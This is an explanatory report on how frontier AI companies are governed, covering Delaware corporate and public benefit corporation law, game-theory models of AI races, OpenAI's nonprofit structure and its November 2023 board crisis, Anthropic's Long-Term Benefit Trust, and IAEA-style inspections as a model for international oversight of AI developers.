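# Governing the private companies that develop superintelligence: shareholder control, transparency and international regulation

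## Who controls an AI company and who bears its risks

The governance of frontier AI companies is the mix of law, contract and custom that determines who makes decisions at the firms training the most capable general AI models, and who can overrule them. The policy researcher Ball (2025) notes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that these firms intend their systems to match or exceed human intellect. Some aim at superintelligence, AI that surpasses the best humans at almost every intellectual task. If such a system went badly wrong, it could harm people who never bought a share in the company or used its product.

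Founders have tried to guard against this by writing public missions into company charters. Governments have collected pledges and passed disclosure laws, and campaigners have drafted treaties. All of these attempts start from ordinary corporate law, which determines who controls a company by default.

### Directors, shareholders and courts

An American company chooses which state to incorporate in, and that state's law governs its internal affairs. Many large companies, including Meta and Anthropic, choose Delaware. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, a board of directors manages the corporation or directs its management. Shareholders elect the directors at an annual meeting, and the candidates with the most votes win, even without a majority, unless the company has adopted another rule. Holders of most of the voting shares can usually remove a director without giving a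 reason. The board hires and fires the chief executive. Shareholders also vote on a few large transactions, such as mergers, but not on when to release a model or how long to test it.

Directors owe fiduciary duties, which legally require them to act loyally and carefully for the corporation and its shareholders. *The Delaware Way*, an official State of Delaware explainer, says that loyalty requires directors to act in good faith for the corporation and keep their own interests out of it, while care requires them to read the material information critically before deciding. Courts intervene over a lack of care only when it amounts to gross negligence, a drastic departure from what a careful director would do. Even then, the corporation's charter may excuse directors from paying damages, though the Delaware Code does not allow this for disloyalty.

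This leniency comes from the business judgment rule. Delaware courts presume that a board's decision was sound, even if it turned out badly, as long as most of the directors had no conflicting interest in it and acted carefully and in good faith. The reasoning is that shareholders want directors to take sensible risks without fearing a lawsuit over every failure. So a board that reads the safety reports is unlikely to be held liable in a Delaware court, whether it releases a model early or holds it back for a year.

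Who elects the board depends on how the company distributes votes. The default is one vote per share, but the Delaware Code lets a company issue classes of shares with full, limited or no voting power. Founders use these classes to sell most of a company while keeping control of it, a practice that Google's 2004 stock market listing made respectable, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024). At Meta, insiders hold shares with ten votes each and the public holds shares with one. Mark Zuckerberg owned 13.6% of the equity in the period covered by a 2024 court opinion, which gave him an outright majority of votes. A founder who holds 13.6% of a company in ten-vote shares, while everyone else holds one-vote shares, casts about 61% of the votes and so chooses the board that is supposed to supervise him.

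### Whose interests count

Vice Chancellor Laster's opinion in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024) is the clearest recent statement of whom directors serve. James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder, argued that Meta's directors should consider the damage the company does to the rest of the economy, because most of its investors also hold shares across that economy. Laster dismissed the case, holding that directors owe their duties to shareholders as investors in that one company, whatever else those shareholders own.

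Laster called the underlying problem, which economists call a negative externality, a serious concern. In his example, a factory can use a cheap, dirty process or a costly, clean one. If it picks the dirty process, the owners keep all of the extra profit while the neighbourhood absorbs most of the pollution. He thought regulation was the right tool for dealing with this and called corporate law "a poor vehicle", partly because any company that disliked stricter Delaware law could move its incorporation to another state. Delaware law does support regulation by forbidding directors to knowingly break the law for profit, even when the fine would be smaller than the gain. A statute on AI safety would therefore constrain a Delaware board more than its penalties alone would.

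Directors may choose caution to protect outsiders even when no statute requires it, but outsiders cannot force them to. Views differ on how directors may justify that choice. Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware whom Laster quotes, wrote that they may consider other interests only as a means to shareholders' welfare. A post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog argues that the court's language is too narrow and that boards may avoid external harms if they wish, protected by the business judgment rule. The two views differ little in practice, because a board can nearly always defend caution as good for the company in the long run. Laster himself accepts that a company that becomes a pariah cannot create lasting value.

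A company can write different duties into its charter. The ready-made version is the public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit form that Anthropic adopted and OpenAI later chose for its own business. The Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* tells PBC directors to balance three interests:

- the shareholders' financial interests
- the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects
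- the specific public benefit named in the charter

The enforcement provisions are much weaker than that list. Directors satisfy the duty if their decision is informed, free of conflicts and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The public benefit does not give them a duty to members of the public. Only shareholders can sue over the balance, and they must hold at least 2% of the shares, alone or together. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2%. The minimum stake in a $1 trillion company is therefore $20 billion if it is unlisted and $2 million if it is listed. An injured outsider can sue for compensation under ordinary injury law, but only after the harm has occurred, and the suit gives them no say in the decision that caused it.

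The reporting duty is also limited. A PBC must tell its shareholders at least every two years how it has pursued its stated benefit, but it does not have to tell anyone else unless its charter or bylaws require it.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 *Harvard Law Review* chapter, reports that many scholars doubt whether public benefit corporation (PBC) law can hold directors to account, and that some find the form nearly redundant because the business judgment rule already protects a socially minded board. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use "amoral drift" to describe how public companies drop social commitments because they fear takeovers and believe directors must maximise share value. The chapter argues that at AI companies the stronger pressure comes from employees and computing suppliers who hold equity. They want profit as much as any investor does, and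 they can also cripple the company by quitting or cutting off its computing power. Most of the evidence comes from a single episode, the failed dismissal of OpenAI's chief executive in 2023, and the chapter describes its account of what happened inside the company as speculative. The incentive is clear enough, though, since OpenAI's staff held shares and its valuation rose from $29 billion to $80 billion in about a year.

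### A release decision in numbers

Suppose an AI company is worth $1 trillion. It would gain $50 billion by releasing a new model early, but the early release would have a 1% chance of causing a disaster that does $20 trillion of damage. Most of this would be external harm, which falls on people who neither own the company nor do business with it.

Under the Delaware Code, shareholders are not normally personally liable for the corporation's debts, so the owners can lose no more than the value of their shares. If the disaster happens and courts award full damages, the company goes bankrupt, the owners lose $1 trillion, and the victims bear the remaining $19 trillion in losses.

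| | Owners | Everyone, owners included |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from early release | $50 billion | $50 billion |
| Loss if the disaster happens | $1 trillion | $20 trillion |
| Expected loss at a 1% chance | $10 billion | $200 billion |
| Expected result | +$40 billion | −$150 billion |
| Release pays if the chance is below | 5% | 0.25% |

The last row shows that for any chance of disaster between 0.25% and 5%, a board that serves its shareholders faithfully would release the model and leave the world worse off. This happens even though no one in the example is reckless or dishonest. Raising the damage to $200 trillion would not change the owners' column.

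The example leaves out several things. Early release also benefits users, who often gain more from a product than they pay for it. For example, a new medicine that arrives a year sooner saves lives. If users' gains came to more than $150 billion, the release would be worthwhile for the world as a whole. However, a dollar figure for mass death is at best a convention, and the people killed cannot be compensated. Executives and shareholders may also fear a catastrophe for reasons unrelated to their shares, since it could harm them too.

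In the example, liability and reputation matter to the owners only through their effect on the company's value, but for smaller harms they can work well. If the possible damage were $500 billion, a court could in principle make the company pay all of it, and the owners' calculation would match the public's. Nobody can measure the 1% chance, so a board that puts it at one in a thousand and a critic who puts it at one in twenty may both be sincere.

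Diversified investors would bear some of the $20 trillion through their other holdings, which was McRitchie's point. Later proposals to spread ownership of AI companies widely grew out of the same idea. Delaware law does not require directors to consider the effect on investors' other holdings.

### The race

A company that accepted all of this could still argue that holding back would achieve nothing, because it cannot stop its rivals and one of them would release its own model anyway.

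Suppose two companies, A and B, are each worth $1 trillion. Each can either race or pace, which means limiting its speed so that safety work keeps up. A company that races alone takes $50 billion of business from the other. If both race, neither takes any. If at least one races, there is a 1% chance of a disaster that destroys both companies, at an expected cost of $10 billion to each. The table shows results in billions of dollars, compared with a world in which both pace.

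| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −60, B: +40 |
| **A races** | A: +40, B: −60 | A: −10, B: −10 |

A does better by racing whether B paces (+40 against 0) or races (−10 against −60). The same is true for B, so both race, and each ends up $10 billion worse off than if both had paced. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The table does not include the $200 billion of expected harm to the world.

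Once A expects B to race, the disaster no longer affects A's decision, because A bears the same $10 billion whether or not it races. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) bases its account of the race to human-level AI on this reasoning. Waiting does not protect a company from a rival's mistake that ruins everyone, although standard investment theory recommends waiting when mistakes are costly and irreversible.

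The reasoning fails if the numbers change enough. Suppose the chance of disaster is 6%, which gives each company an expected cost of $60 billion. If B paces, A now gets −$10 billion from racing and 0 from pacing, so it prefers to pace. If B races, A still prefers to race, because it gets −$60 billion from racing and −$110 billion from pacing. Each company now wants to do whatever the other does, which makes this a stag hunt. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of game-theory scenarios for testing AI models, classifies capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. Credible evidence that the other side is holding back is enough to sustain restraint in a stag hunt. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, each side would cheat even with such evidence, so restraint also requires a penalty for cheating.

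Real companies also choose repeatedly and can respond to each other. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) work out when two profit-seeking firms would hold back without government intervention. In their model, each firm picks a speed between zero and one at every moment, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g. Risk begins once the leading firm's capability exceeds what safety knowledge can handle, and it can grow as that gap widens. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at rate β, where α is larger than β.

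The outcome turns on the effective hazard, a single number for how dangerous racing is:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by departing from it alone, and lasting restraint is not.
- Between that value and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, the pacing strategy is still an equilibrium and unconditional racing no longer is.

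With α = 2, β = 1 and safety research moving at half the firms' top speed, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.9, between the two cutoffs, a leader that slows down against a rival that races regardless earns slightly less than if it had raced from the start (0.3396 against 0.3448 per unit of its initial profit). Slowing down earns the leader more only if the rival also slows down. Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs, which widens the range of hazards at which firms restrain themselves.

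This result is more hopeful than the simple table, but it depends on several conditions. If safety is already far behind, the leader keeps racing even under the pacing strategy. When firms can hide their internal models until deployment, a cheater builds a longer lead before anyone can react, and in the middle range pacing survives only if that delay is short. The firms in the model also count only their own lost profits, so a hazard that is low by their measure could be intolerable to the public. Fudenberg and Koh find that racing wins when the hazard is low by the firms' measure.

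Evidence on how people behave in such races is thin. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of participants choose repeatedly between a safe move of one step and an unsafe move of one and a half. Unsafe moves also paid more immediately but raised the player's own chance of a setback after winning or tying, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Both predictions registered in advance failed. People were no more careful at 90% than at 60%, and their general taste for risk did not predict their choices. In further analysis of data from 338 participants, people chose the unsafe move more often after their opponent had just done so. People who were behind also chose it more often, though that effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. Because these are after-the-fact patterns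 from a game in which no bystander could get hurt, they only hint that fear of losing ground matters.

### The case against outside control

Many economists and lawyers would object that companies are more constrained than this picture suggests. Customers pay for reliable products and stop buying unreliable ones, injured people sue, and a company with a bad reputation loses staff, contracts and sales. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a study of catastrophic risks, takes competitive pressure seriously but warns that competition does not always reduce safety, because liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems can change the result. Whether competition reduces safety in a given market has to be established case by case.

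State control also has dangers. Ball argues that a single government regulator would adapt too slowly and that legal definitions of a "frontier model" become outdated. For example, rules drafted before "reasoning" models, which get much of their ability from a later stage of training, would have missed some of the most capable systems. He also notes that one can doubt whether any group should have absolute control over something so powerful. Fudenberg and Koh cite other critics who warn that intervention could mainly protect the companies already in the lead. Shareholders are not an obvious substitute for the state either. Laster cites the law professors Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock, who point out that investors owning shares in every firm in an industry might gain from less competition and higher prices, at the public's expense.

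Ball proposes private certifiers that compete under government supervision, rather than letting companies govern themselves. Developers could opt in, and those that met a heightened standard of care would be protected from injury lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model. This protection would remove some deterrence against harms that a company could afford to pay for, but much less against a $20 trillion disaster, for which a lawsuit could recover only a twentieth of the damage.

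The main weakness of the market argument is that a company can lose no more than it is worth. Lost customers, court judgments and a ruined reputation all work by reducing that worth. They are good reasons to expect companies to take care over ordinary harms, but not to expect enough care over a small chance of harm far greater than the company's value, for which any compensation would also come too late.

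### Three tests of public control

A company meets public standards to the extent that it is accountable for its most dangerous decisions to the people who bear the risk as well as to its owners. That depends on who makes the decisions, who outside the company has enough access to check what it is doing and find out if it is wrong, and who can stop a decision or reverse it before the harm is done.

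In a Delaware corporation with no special arrangements, the board and the managers it appoints make the decisions. Shareholders receive reports, and outsiders see what the company chooses to publish or what other laws require it to disclose. Whoever holds most of the votes can replace the board, but that takes time and does not in itself recall a model. Everyone else has to persuade a court or a government to act, and can do so only if the company has broken a law or is about to.

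## 2015 to 2023: company charters meant to put a public mission first

Founders can depart from the default rules of corporate law by putting a charity in charge of the business, limiting what investors earn, or letting people with no stake in the company choose its directors. OpenAI and Anthropic tried these methods. The managers of DeepMind, an AI laboratory that Google had bought, asked Google for similar independence.

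### OpenAI's nonprofit and its charter

In December 2015, OpenAI (2015) introduced itself as a nonprofit research company "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Sam Altman and Elon Musk were its co-chairs. They were responding partly to Google, which had bought DeepMind, then the leading AI company, the year before. *Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter from legal experts, nonprofit representatives and former OpenAI employees, reproduces a 2015 message in which Altman wrote that humanity would almost certainly develop AI anyway, and that it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first".

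Backers committed $1 billion to OpenAI, which expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years. As a nonprofit, it raised $130.5 million in donations. Luigi Zingales, one of the two economists who developed the idea of "amoral drift", explains in Chicago Booth's *Profit or Purpose?* that OpenAI had no owners or shareholders, and that its board had to make sure its assets and work served the public. Usually only a nonprofit's own directors and the state attorney general can sue to enforce that duty.

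In 2018, OpenAI published a charter that set out how it would pursue its mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits everyone. OpenAI wrote in the charter that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". The charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is a less demanding standard than superintelligence, because a system could meet it while the best experts still outperformed it at many intellectual tasks.

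The charter's most unusual clause committed OpenAI to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. In a two-company race, where neither firm wants to be the only one to slow down, either firm can end the race on its own by joining the other.

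However, OpenAI would decide whether a rival fit that description and how close it was to AGI, and it left the terms to case-by-case agreements. The clause also did not cover a rival that OpenAI considered careless, which is the kind a cautious company would most want to beat. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and other AGI developers to solve safety problems before going further, but he does not repeat the promise to stop competing.

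### The capped-profit company

Donations did not cover the computing power that large AI models need. In March 2019, OpenAI (2019) announced a for-profit partnership, OpenAI LP, that could sell stakes to investors and give stakes to staff. The partnership capped the return on each stake, and everything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. The cap for the first round of investors was 100 times their investment, and OpenAI expected to set lower multiples in later rounds. In TechCrunch's example, a $10 million investment would reach the cap after returning $1 billion.

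OpenAI wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that it capped investors' returns because it wanted to share the benefits and did not want an incentive to capture value without limit and risk deploying something catastrophically dangerous. But a cap this high changes incentives only after enormous success. An investor who has earned 20 times the original stake still gains from further profit, and so has the same reason as an ordinary shareholder to favour an early release. OpenAI could also change the cap. The Economist reported in 2023 that a rule change would raise it by 20% a year from 2025, which would double it in about four years.

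The stronger safeguard was the nonprofit's control of the business. *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries* (Aprill, Loui and Horwitz, 2024) traces this control through OpenAI's filings and public statements. The nonprofit owned OpenAI GP LLC, which ran OpenAI LP as its general partner while the other partners only invested. OpenAI GP LLC also managed another subsidiary, in which Microsoft came to own 49%. The nonprofit's board therefore governed the whole group.

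OpenAI's investors and employees agreed in writing that the mission came before their returns and that the company might never make a profit. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold stakes in the partnership, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. According to The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders*, Microsoft invested $1 billion at first and more than $13 billion by 2024 without getting a board seat. Altman listed these safeguards to Congress in May 2023 and added that the nonprofit would govern any AGI the company built.

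Outsiders had few ways to hold the board to its mission, so the public's protection depended on the judgment of a few directors. Delaware's attorney general could sue, and perhaps California's could too, but Aprill and colleagues describe Delaware as "remarkably hands-off" with nonprofits and say regulators' budgets are depleted. The federal tax authority mainly checks that a charity serves some valid charitable purpose, and is largely unconcerned if the charity changes that purpose.

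### DeepMind's attempt to gain independence

Google reportedly paid between $400 million and $650 million for DeepMind in 2014. 9to5Google, citing the magazine *1843*, describes a contract from the year before the purchase called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. It reportedly prevented Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property and gave an ethics board sole control of any AGI that DeepMind created. The companies did not reveal who sat on the board, but DeepMind's three founders were rumoured to be members. The account of the contract comes from one unnamed person familiar with the deal.

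DeepMind's managers later spent years negotiating for more independence. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that Google's parent company, Alphabet, ended the talks in late April 2021. The managers had proposed a partial spin-out and a legal structure like those nonprofit groups use, reportedly arguing that no single company should control AI as powerful as the kind they were researching. Instead of the company gaining that independence, an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review its work.

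If the earlier contract had been as strong as the unnamed person believed, DeepMind's leaders would have had less reason to seek a new structure. They were also in a weak position to get one, because Google already owned the laboratory and was paying for its large losses, so it could refuse. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, wrote their rules before they took most of their investors' money.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

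Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic as a public benefit corporation (PBC). Its 2021 certificate of incorporation committed it to developing AI for humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement", which later versions changed to humanity's long-term benefit (Willison, 2026). Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company wanted more than PBC status because that status does not make directors answerable to the public. Unlike customers and suppliers, the general public has no contract with a company, so it cannot bargain over the costs the company imposes on it.

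Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body of five trustees with no financial stake in the company. It first appeared as a committee in the company's 2021 investment documents, and Anthropic put the final version in place in 2023. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), who helped design the trust as Anthropic's outside lawyers, describe how it works in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The trust holds Class T shares, which have very little financial value but let the trustees elect some of the company's five directors.

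The trust's power to elect directors grew in stages, from one director to two and then three, a majority of the board. The last stage would begin on 24 May 2027 or eight months after Anthropic's board determined that the company had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. Anthropic reasoned that a young company works best with simple governance and needs more checks as its effects on society grow. *Anthropic’s Certificate of Incorporation*, a 2024 post on the blog AI Lab Watch, dates the trust's right to a second seat to July 2024 and to a third to November 2024. The trustees were due to elect their first director in September 2023 but acted late, and the election of the technology executive Jay Kreps became public only in May 2024.

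Anthropic's board chose the first trustees, who elect their successors for one-year terms after consulting the company. Trustees can request any information they reasonably need, although the company may withhold some of it, such as confidential customer data. They also receive advance notice of certain major corporate changes. Anthropic did not expect them to intervene in ordinary business. It hoped they would ensure that its leaders had reasons to test models carefully for catastrophic risks, even if that meant reaching the market later. The powers Anthropic described do not include blocking a release. Trustees who thought a model too dangerous to release would have to persuade the directors or replace the ones the trust had elected.

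There were three ways to change the arrangement. The trustees and shareholders could agree on a change. The trustees and directors could also agree on one until the trust gained its majority. Finally, a large enough majority of shareholders could act without the trustees, a power that Morley and colleagues call a failsafe that protects shareholders' interests. The certificate of incorporation offers two ways to reach the required vote, and both became harder in November 2025.

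| Votes needed to change the trust's powers | Before November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Either** all three of these groups: | | |
| Founders' voting common shares | Majority | 75% |
| Shares from the first investment round (Series A) | Majority | 50% |
| Other voting preferred shares | Majority | 75% |
| **Or** all voting shares except the trust's | 75% | 85% |

Changing this part of the certificate also requires approval from 75% of the board, or four of the five directors. Once the trust has elected three directors, at least two of them must agree to any such change. This protects the trust well, as long as the directors it elects stay loyal to its purpose.

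Critics focused on the shareholders' power to override the trustees. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, written before the share thresholds for an override became public, warned that a few investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, might hold enough shares to do so. The AI Lab Watch author later judged the thresholds reasonable, but only tentatively, because public documents did not show who held which shares. The trust agreement was also still unpublished.

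Another problem is enforcement if the trustees do too little. The agreement lets the company and some large, long-standing shareholders enforce the trust. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* points out that shareholders might sue trustees who harm the company, but would be unlikely to sue trustees who allow a profitable but unsafe strategy. Two of the first five trustees had also left by the time the chapter appeared, and the trust had not replaced them.

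### November 2023: OpenAI's board fires its chief executive

Three weeks after Morley and colleagues published their description of the trust, OpenAI's board used the strongest power it had.

- **Friday 17 November:** Four of the nonprofit's six directors removed Altman as chief executive and as a director. Their short public statement accused him of not being "consistently candid" with the board. They also removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as the board's chair, and he resigned from the company. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.
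- **Saturday 18 November:** The Information reported that the firing had endangered a planned sale of employees' shares, which would have valued OpenAI at $86 billion.
- **Sunday 19 November:** Talks about Altman's return failed, and the board chose Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming company Twitch, to replace Murati.
- **Monday 20 November:** Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman. Almost all of OpenAI's employees, about 95% by Wired's count, threatened to follow them unless the board resigned. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed their letter even though he had voted for the firing.
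- **Tuesday 21 November:** Late in the evening, OpenAI announced a deal for Altman to return under a new board.
- **Wednesday 29 November:** Altman formally resumed his job, and OpenAI gave Microsoft a non-voting observer's place at board meetings.

The directors had the legal right to fire Altman. The nonprofit had no shareholders who could vote them out, and investors had accepted in writing that the mission came first. According to Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control*, OpenAI's chief strategy officer reportedly told director Helen Toner that she had violated her duties by voting for the firing. But Toner owed her duties to the nonprofit's mission, so reducing the value of investors' stakes would not in itself have breached them.

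The directors backed down because others could take away the staff and computing power OpenAI needed, not because a court or regulator forced them to. Employees had had few chances to sell their shares, and after Altman's firing outside investors began pulling out of the planned share sale and considered valuing the company's equity at zero. Microsoft made the staff's threat to leave credible by promising jobs to all of them. It also supplied OpenAI's computing power, and Altman had once told an interviewer that losing access to Microsoft's servers would leave the company's work "effectively paralyzed".

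The board could still have refused, but it would then have controlled a company with almost no staff, while the company's former employees continued much the same work at Microsoft, a listed company with no comparable charter. Even directors who did not care about the share price could reasonably have concluded that this would not help humanity.

Only one of the independent directors who had voted to remove Altman, the technology entrepreneur Adam D'Angelo, kept his seat. Bret Taylor, a former chief executive of Salesforce, became chair, and the economist Larry Summers joined. The sale of employees' shares went ahead in February 2024.

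### Amoral drift and the employees' shares

Hart and Zingales attribute amoral drift at listed companies to takeover bids. A bidder who plans to raise a "clean" company's profits by making it "dirty" can offer shareholders a higher price. A shareholder with one vote among millions feels hardly any responsibility for the outcome and accepts the offer. Boards that want to keep control anticipate such bids and make their companies dirty first. The defences that Hart and Zingales discuss, such as shares with unequal votes or a board like a charitable foundation's, all take power away from shareholders.

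The *Harvard Law Review* chapter argues that OpenAI and Anthropic adopted this kind of defence against a threat they barely faced, since they were private companies with no crowd of small shareholders for a bidder to win over. The danger came from employees and suppliers with equity, whom the chapter calls superstakeholders. Workers on fixed salaries and suppliers paid in cash usually prefer a stable company. Giving them shares makes a risky strategy more attractive, because they gain so much if it succeeds.

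The events of November 2023 clearly support this argument's claim about leverage. Employees and Microsoft reversed a decision that no shareholder could have overturned by voting. The evidence about motive is weaker. Staff may have signed the letter out of loyalty to Altman, anger at a sudden and poorly explained decision, or fear that the company would collapse. A workforce with no shares might have done the same. Aprill and colleagues remark that the letter would have meant more if its signatories had not stood to gain from OpenAI's valuation. That financial stake is a reason to doubt their motives, but it does not show what they were.

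Investors also had more influence than the chapter suggests. The employees' shares were worth a lot only if outsiders would buy them, so the buyers could put pressure on the board without having any votes in the nonprofit.

It is also unclear how far the dispute was about safety. The New York Times reported that some directors thought Altman was too focused on expansion, and he had reportedly clashed with Toner over a paper of hers that touched on the rush set off by ChatGPT's release. But Toner denied that the board wanted to slow OpenAI's work and said the issue was whether the board could supervise the company. The crisis therefore tested the board's power to replace a chief executive it did not trust, but not its power to stop a dangerous model.

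One could argue that the directors used a sound structure badly. They gave staff little explanation, changed interim chief executives within days and lacked Microsoft's support. The chapter suggests that the board may have misread the power of employees and Microsoft, partly because it was so far removed from daily work. Aprill and colleagues also stress that even careful structures are "for naught" unless directors fulfil their duties. However, they think that the directors who fired Altman may have been fulfilling theirs, and that he had become so powerful that he, not the board, was in charge. Fan and Nguyen, in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, attribute the friction to pairing a nonprofit with a for-profit company.

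The board might well have succeeded with better preparation. If the directors had documented their case and chosen a successor whom the staff trusted, they could have divided the employees, and Microsoft's job offers would have mattered less without a mass departure. But if the board could dismiss the chief executive only when employees and the main supplier agreed, its control was much weaker than the charter and Altman's testimony implied. One failed attempt is not enough evidence to divide the blame between the directors and the company's governance structure.

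Anthropic's trust did not remove this kind of pressure. The company's staff also hold shares, and Google and Amazon have invested heavily in it. The trustees are one step further from the business than OpenAI's directors were, and according to the chapter, people on one-year terms are unlikely to come to feel strongly responsible for it.

As one remedy, the chapter considers giving employees more shares if the company meets safety goals and fewer if accidents happen. Someone independent would have to measure safety, and a typical three-year award would expire before some dangers appeared. The chapter also considers raising money through low-interest debt that converts to equity if the founders abandon their mission. The conversion would dilute the existing owners, which gives them a reason to defend the mission. The company could use the money to pay staff in cash instead of shares, but it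 would have to find enough lenders willing to accept a low return. Employees and investors who doubt the dangers can also take their skills and money to a less cautious rival. The chapter concludes that citizens who consider the threat serious should not leave it to private arrangements.

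## 2023 and 2024: voluntary pledges and the first plans for an international authority

Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) six months before the company's board fired Altman. It proposes that an international authority should supervise companies like OpenAI, and defines superintelligence as AI "dramatically more capable than even AGI". The three thought that within ten years AI could outperform experts in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. Their plan would bind every leading developer, whereas a charter binds only the company that adopts it.

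### OpenAI's plan

The leading developers would coordinate either by joining a project set up by major governments or by agreeing to limit how much AI capability grows each year. An international authority would also supervise every project above a threshold of capability or of resources such as computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict how widely a developer deployed a model. That last power would let someone outside a company stop a release, which Anthropic's trustees cannot do. Companies could first adopt parts of the scheme voluntarily, and individual countries could then make those parts compulsory.

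Capability has no agreed unit, so a cap on its yearly growth would probably have to limit computing power instead. The political scientist Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, a DeepMind co-founder who ran the AI company Inflection at the time, report in *The AI power paradox* (2023) that the computation used to train the most powerful models had grown tenfold every year for a decade. If a rule let this computation only double each year, training the largest model after three years would take 8 times the original amount instead of 1,000 times. Better algorithms would still let capability grow faster than the rule suggests.

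Altman and his colleagues opposed trying to stop superintelligence, partly because that would take "something like a global surveillance regime". A cap on the pace of development would need much of the same surveillance, since a hidden project could break it as easily as a ban. However, developers who could keep making money under a cap would have less reason to hide. OpenAI also wanted people around the world to decide democratically on the limits for AI systems, but admitted that it did not yet know how to arrange this.

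### The entrenchment objection

The Canadian writer Stephen Downes called the plan "a bid to entrench the major players in their leadership" in *Governance of superintelligence*, a blog post named after OpenAI's own. New entrants would have to satisfy inspectors and auditors that OpenAI did not face while it was growing. Downes also asked why anyone would entrust the governance of AI to the corporations that created it. His worry is a form of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules that govern it to its own advantage.

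OpenAI had tried to answer this in its post. Companies and open-source projects below "a significant capability threshold" would need no licences or audits, and only the largest efforts would come under the authority.

Suppose the rules cost $50 million a year to comply with and apply to any developer that spends more than $200 million on training. A start-up that spends $50 million pays nothing extra, a challenger that spends $500 million pays an extra 10%, and a leader that spends $5 billion pays an extra 1%. The threshold protects small firms, but it does less for a mid-sized company that is about to catch up with the leaders. Who sets the threshold matters a great deal, and the leading companies have the most money and expertise to influence that choice.

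Still, a company can have a selfish reason to support a rule that the public also needs. An authority with the powers OpenAI described could have delayed OpenAI's own products too. Downes's objection is a good reason to keep the companies from writing the rules, but it does not show that inspections are unnecessary.

### How nuclear inspections work

OpenAI took as its model the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes peaceful nuclear technology and checks that countries do not use it to make weapons. These checks, known as safeguards, begin with a country's own declaration. It covers the type, quantity, location and use of the country's nuclear material, according to the IAEA's *Safeguards Basics*.

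Inspectors then compare the declaration with the operator's records and with what they find on site. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit group, they return regularly to check seals and collect surveillance video, while other equipment sends them data remotely. The IAEA's *Safeguards explained* says the agency judges each year whether the country is keeping its obligations.

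Much of the work is bookkeeping. If a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 50 kg and ships out 60 kg, it should have 90 kg left. If inspectors find only 82 kg, then 8 kg is missing, roughly enough for a bomb, and the operator has to explain where it went.

Under the IAEA's statute, inspectors report violations to the director general, who passes the report to a board of member states. The board must call on the country to correct the violation and must report it to the United Nations (UN) Security Council and General Assembly. The agency can also cut off its own assistance, demand the return of material it supplied and suspend the country's membership rights. Heavier penalties, such as UN sanctions, depend on the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto them.

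Iran's recent case shows how little the agency can do when a country resists. *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council* (Gauquelin and Zappei, 2026) reports that inspectors had been shut out of Iran's key nuclear sites since June 2025, when Israel and the United States attacked some of them. The agency had calculated that Iran held about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, close to the 90% needed for a bomb, but it no longer knew what had happened to the stockpile. In September 2026 the board voted 23 to 3 to refer Iran to the Security Council. Russia and China voted against, and because either can veto sanctions, the referral was largely symbolic. North Korea went further, expelling inspectors and leaving the agency in 1994, as Quartz noted in its coverage of OpenAI's plan.

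The wider record is better than these cases suggest. *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review, counts 69 countries that were at some time potentially able to pursue nuclear weapons. Ten acquired them, and seven others started a programme but gave it up. The review attributes this record to a mix of treaties, norms, export controls, American pressure and domestic politics, so nobody can say how much of the success is due to the inspectors.

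### What AI inspectors could and could not count

The comparison with AI works best for hardware. Training a frontier model takes a great deal of electricity and huge numbers of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make. Inspectors could count the chips in a data centre, read its electricity meters and compare both with what the company had declared. OpenAI thought tracking computing power and energy could make its plan workable, and Bremmer and Suleyman suggested applying arms-control monitoring to chips and data centres.

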